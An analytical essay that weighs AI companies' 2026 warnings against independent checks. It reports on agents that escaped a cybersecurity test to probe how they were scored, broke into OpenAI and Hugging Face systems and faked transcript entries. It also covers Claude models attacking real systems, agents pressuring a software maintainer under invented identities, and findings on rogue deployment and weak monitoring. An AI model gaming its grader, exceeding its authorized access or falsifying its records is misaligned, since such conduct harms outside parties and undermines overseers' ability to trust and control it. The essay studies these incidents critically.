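Eric Schmidt is a more complicated case. In 2016, while at Google's parent company, Alphabet, he answered a question about AI causing extinction by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023, after leaving, he was calling AI an existential risk. He may have felt freer to speak once he had left, but AI had also improved a great deal in those seven years. Swoboda and colleagues also note that his later concern was mainly about malicious use, whereas the 2016 question was about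 AI itself causing extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues also point out that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have typically played down risks. This is a reason to discount reassurance at least as heavily as warnings. AI may be unusual, though, because a reputation for dangerous power might impress investors.

OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model is a seller's reassurance, but it is not quite cheap talk, because customers and researchers can test some of it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. A company's report on its own safety tests falls somewhere between the two. Outsiders might catch a false result, but they are much less likely to notice a test that the company ran but didn't report. The description also only compares Astra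 with OpenAI's other models. Astra could behave better than every earlier model and still be more dangerous, because it can do more.

Statements that hurt the speaker deserve less skepticism. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its previous model, and a company would not readily make that up about its own product. Suppose a company would admit such a weakness only 40% of the time when it existed, but would invent one only 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 20, and the admission should raise the probability that the weakness exists from 10% to about 69%. The admission is much stronger evidence than the warnings in the table because the company would so rarely make it falsely.

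### Does talk of extinction feed investment?

How often a company would warn without cause depends partly on whether warnings bring in money. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related charge, which they call the Distraction Argument. They found versions of it in a 2023 *Nature* editorial and in remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, among other places. They reconstruct it roughly as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment; (b) technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation; (c) AI companies steer discussion towards future risks; and (d) politicians concentrate on laws about AI that does not exist yet.
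2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does now.
3. Therefore it distracts people from the harm that AI does now.

The claim about investment is closest to Marciniak's suspicion. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose while people were talking about extinction. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they see no evidence that the talk caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made more people worry. They add that more investment need not distract from present harms, since some of it could pay for work on them.

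ChatGPT probably explains most of the growth, but talk of extinction may have contributed too. Fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, so it has helped to raise money at least once. Swoboda and colleagues are right that the critics have not shown a general effect, but their own explanation doesn't rule one out.

They reject the other three effects mainly with counterexamples. Many academics and others with no company to protect signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Google's chief executive told employees that biased images from its Gemini model were "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline, so companies do pay attention to present harms. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophic risk. That last example is weaker now, because in 2025 he signed SB 53, which covers frontier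 developers. Still, the legislature has passed laws on both subjects, so neither has distracted it much from the other.

They object to the second premise on the grounds that attention is not a fixed quantity, and that concern about extinction may even draw attention to other risks. They concede that there may be trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might reduce present harms while doing little to reduce the risk of extinction.

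A critic could make the argument from self-interest against this analysis too. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote it, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. By Walton's test this matters little, because the objections do not depend on Uuk's credibility and readers can judge them for themselves.

Even a successful Distraction Argument would show only that talk of extinction has bad effects, and a true warning can have bad effects too. Its claim about investment is relevant because, if warnings reliably attracted money, companies would have more reason to give them when there was no danger, and each warning would be weaker evidence. Nobody has measured how often companies do this, so a critic who dismisses every warning from an AI company is guessing that companies are as likely to warn when there is no danger as when there is.

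## What independent checks found about the dangers announced

Outsiders have checked several of the dangers that AI companies announced in 2026. These checks are most informative about hacking, because a tester can give a model a target system and see whether it breaks into it. They are much less informative about extinction or a world takeover, which nobody can stage as a test.

### The July break-in

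Marciniak gave Bąk a fairly full account of the July incident. He said that during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got around the limits of their environment, gained unintended internet access, communicated through forbidden channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. Asked whether people could have shut the agents down at any time, he said that ultimately they could, but that the incident showed the reaction "is not always immediate". He thought the agents had exceeded expectations but had not taken control.

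The most detailed outside account was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published a few weeks earlier, on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

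OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the flaws could not be exploited, and agents with these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them set up the message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July.

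The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was marked. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached improperly. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without the break-in by handing in the answers they already had.

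Marciniak's account agrees with the investigators' on the main facts, but "exceeded expectations" understates what happened. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes the investigators saw were small trials meant to fool the scorer, not people, but a faked transcript would mislead a human reader too.

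Marciniak was right that the agents did not take control of the world, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they tried. They did gain a limited kind of control, through administrator access to a system that supplied OpenAI's agents with software. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. An agent focused on its own survival probably wouldn't do that, but an agent loyal to a large group of other agents could be just as hard to manage.

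His remark about the reaction was, if anything, too gentle. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, five days after the first message. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why, so someone may or may not have shut them down.

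OpenAI chose the dates and approved the questions that the investigators could examine, and it could remove non-public information from what they published. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model involved, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for allowing an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American crash investigators get.

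The agreed questions also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what a listener most needs to know when judging a doom warning. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". That is an informed opinion about what may come next, and it goes further than the investigation did.

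### Other cases known by September

Marciniak told Bąk that "we know one case", meaning the July break-in. Taken literally, this was wrong, because several other cases were public by the time he spoke.

Anthropic had disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after hearing about OpenAI's incident and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps it run such tests.

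The three Claude models involved behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing booby-trapped software would be wrong if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published it. Fifteen real systems ran the software. A newer research model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) similarly judged that the models in both companies' incidents seemed to be concentrating on their assigned tests.

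Anthropic was assessing itself here, and it had an interest in sounding reassuring. According to thezvi, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. A company that used every scare as publicity would have had little reason to send that letter.

The fifth case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst incident, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the person in charge of a public software project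 to accept malicious code, but that person refused.

AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters, and it could not say when, or how far, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Scientific American covered the incident that week in *AI agents went rogue again*. This incident and the one involving a German-language website, which Reuters reported in early September, bring the number of publicly known incidents to six.

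Marciniak may have meant that OpenAI's was the only case in which models broke out of a closed test by themselves. If so, he was probably right, because Anthropic and AISI had both left their tests open, one by accident and the other on purpose. But if models from two companies did such things under three different testers, carelessness at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation. In all three cases, however, people had asked the agents to hack something, so the incidents are weak evidence about Marciniak's harmless example, an agent that looks up new papers every Friday.

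### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Most people who doubted the claim could not check it because they had no access to the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one critic who thought that the announcement seemed "overhyped" and that Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden".

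AISI did have access, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up" in a field that was already improving fast. In May AISI added that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both far exceeded its earlier trends, though it could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

The fullest review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group examined the two halves of Anthropic's claim separately. To measure how well models exploit flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

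Critics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. Epoch AI explains that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that both models were already near the maximum score on several older tests. Newer tests showed a clearer difference between them. One was ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents were attempting in July. Its developers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws it contains can be exploited in the usual setting, so perhaps 30–40% of those agents had a task that could not be done.

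The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. The developers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than its predecessors.

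Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. That supports about half of what Anthropic announced. The better-supported half, about exploiting flaws, is the more alarming one, because an attacker has to exploit a flaw to do any damage. Some people who had repeated the warning later became less sure of it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had called too alarmist about the model, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

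As with GPT-2, evidence that a model could do harm did not establish that it would. Sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 had gone on sale without causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's defenders can reply that its delayed release gave companies time to repair their software. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and held them back from general release until June, when its safeguards were stronger. He thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. Outsiders can confirm the delay more easily than the size of the lead.

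### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 December AISI published a demanding test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a research company's computer network, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

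Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra took control of the part of the network it had to reach in all 11 runs it finished, while an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

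The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and, for technical reasons, turned off one important Windows security feature on the network. The network had automatic protection, but nobody was watching it or responding to the attack. It was also small, had no real users and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. AISI had also mistakenly let the models reach internal machines from the start, so they did not have to break into the outer ones first. The test therefore shows that the models could take over a hardened network from a favourable position, but not that they could have got into that position.

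AISI plans to test both starting points. It regards the results as a minimum, since a bigger budget or human help might improve them. AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but, according to Help Net Security, cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

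Irregular, the testing company involved in Anthropic's incidents, had also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber as a set of challenges on real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench as a test of whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
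| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI. The improvement from one model to the next is still clear, except at the Elite level, where neither solved any challenges. AISI's perfect scores need to be considered together with the models' failure at that level.

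Outside tests of Astra have supported OpenAI's warning about hacking better than its reassurance about the model's conduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both statements could be true, because a model may respect its limits more often in general but less often in one kind of task. But AISI was testing for the kind of behaviour that had surprised it in July, where an improvement would have been especially welcome.

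### Anthropic's "low" rating

Anthropic published its own reassurance in August, in a 186-page Risk Report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the report covers the threats of misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment is the closest of these to what Marciniak doubted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". The company also admitted to a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

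METR examined the first part on 20 October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but, as thezvi also notes, it questioned how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' still limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on material withheld from the public version, it also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

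METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would have produced the same rating even when the risk was higher, the rating is nearly worthless as evidence. METR agreed with the rating for its own reason, which was based on the models' limits and so becomes weaker as models improve.

METR had looked at loss of control more directly in the spring, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge. The risk of catastrophe could still be low if people could find and stop such a group before it did much damage. But this finding is closer to the subject of the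 doom warnings than any hacking score.

### Amodei's forecast

Amodei predicted that a swarm capable of taking over the internet would arrive in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. As of December 2026, it is too early to tell whether he was right.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of his forecast than for others. The swarm would need to be very good at hacking, and Zero Energy suggests that single models were approaching that level faster than AISI had expected. It would need to be willing to break the rules, as the agents were in July. It would also need to spread across a huge number of different networks and stay there while people tried to remove it. Zero Energy had no defenders, and the July agents lost their access once Hugging Face shut them out, so neither tested persistence on that scale.

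The forecast will be hard to judge even in September 2027, because Amodei wrote about what a swarm might be *capable* of. An uneventful year would not prove him wrong, since his supporters could say that a capable swarm had existed but caused no harm. Each side will probably judge the forecast by what it already believes unless they agree on a fairer test beforehand. One such test could simulate many separate networks with competent defenders and see whether a group of agents could keep control of them for several weeks.

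A takeover of the internet would still be a long way from human extinction. An attack on hospitals or power stations could kill people, but a model's ability to seize a research company's network does not show that it could kill everyone or would try to. The tests above measured neither, and the survey of researchers measured only what they expect. Marciniak's statement that nobody has confirmed that such models can take control of the world was still true in December, but it offers limited reassurance because the clearest confirmation would be an actual takeover.

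### Marciniak's own remarks on mathematics and codes

Marciniak, like Amodei, qualified his remarks. He told Bąk that "at the present stage" it was hard to say whether AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. He still expected people to play an essential part in proving the hardest theorems, though he said a proof might come with a great deal of help from AI, or from a system combining AI models with computer checking.

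The answer came about two months later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

The proof does not refute Marciniak, who had not predicted that AI would fail. His expectation about people also partly held up. Alpöge guided the approach, although the blogger Zvi quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Combining a model with computer checking is close to what Marciniak had described. He had thought AI especially good at finding counterexamples, whereas this proof showed that a conjecture is true, but he had also said that AI's role should not be reduced to refuting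 things.

The episode shows more about how fast AI is improving than about his judgement. He is a professional mathematician, yet he could not tell whether AI could do something in mathematics that it helped to do about two months later. His answer was sensible, and few of his colleagues could have done better. But he also thought it was not yet time to be afraid of AI, and that view depends on how fast AI will improve at things outside his field. It deserves at least as much uncertainty as his view on the Riemann hypothesis. So does Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months, which could be too short or too long.

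Marciniak's other example of an alarming report was the claim that quantum computers would soon break every cipher. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, may seem relevant. In it, the two companies said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so the public cannot check the claim. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the American government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat.

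These weaknesses do not test what Marciniak said, because they are mathematical and the companies found them with AI, whereas he was talking about quantum computers. A large quantum computer would threaten some widely used ciphers by running calculations that ordinary computers cannot finish in a reasonable time. The companies said their findings do not affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand such a machine. Marciniak was right to treat "every cipher" as an exaggeration, but the December announcement is no evidence of how soon a quantum computer will break any cipher.
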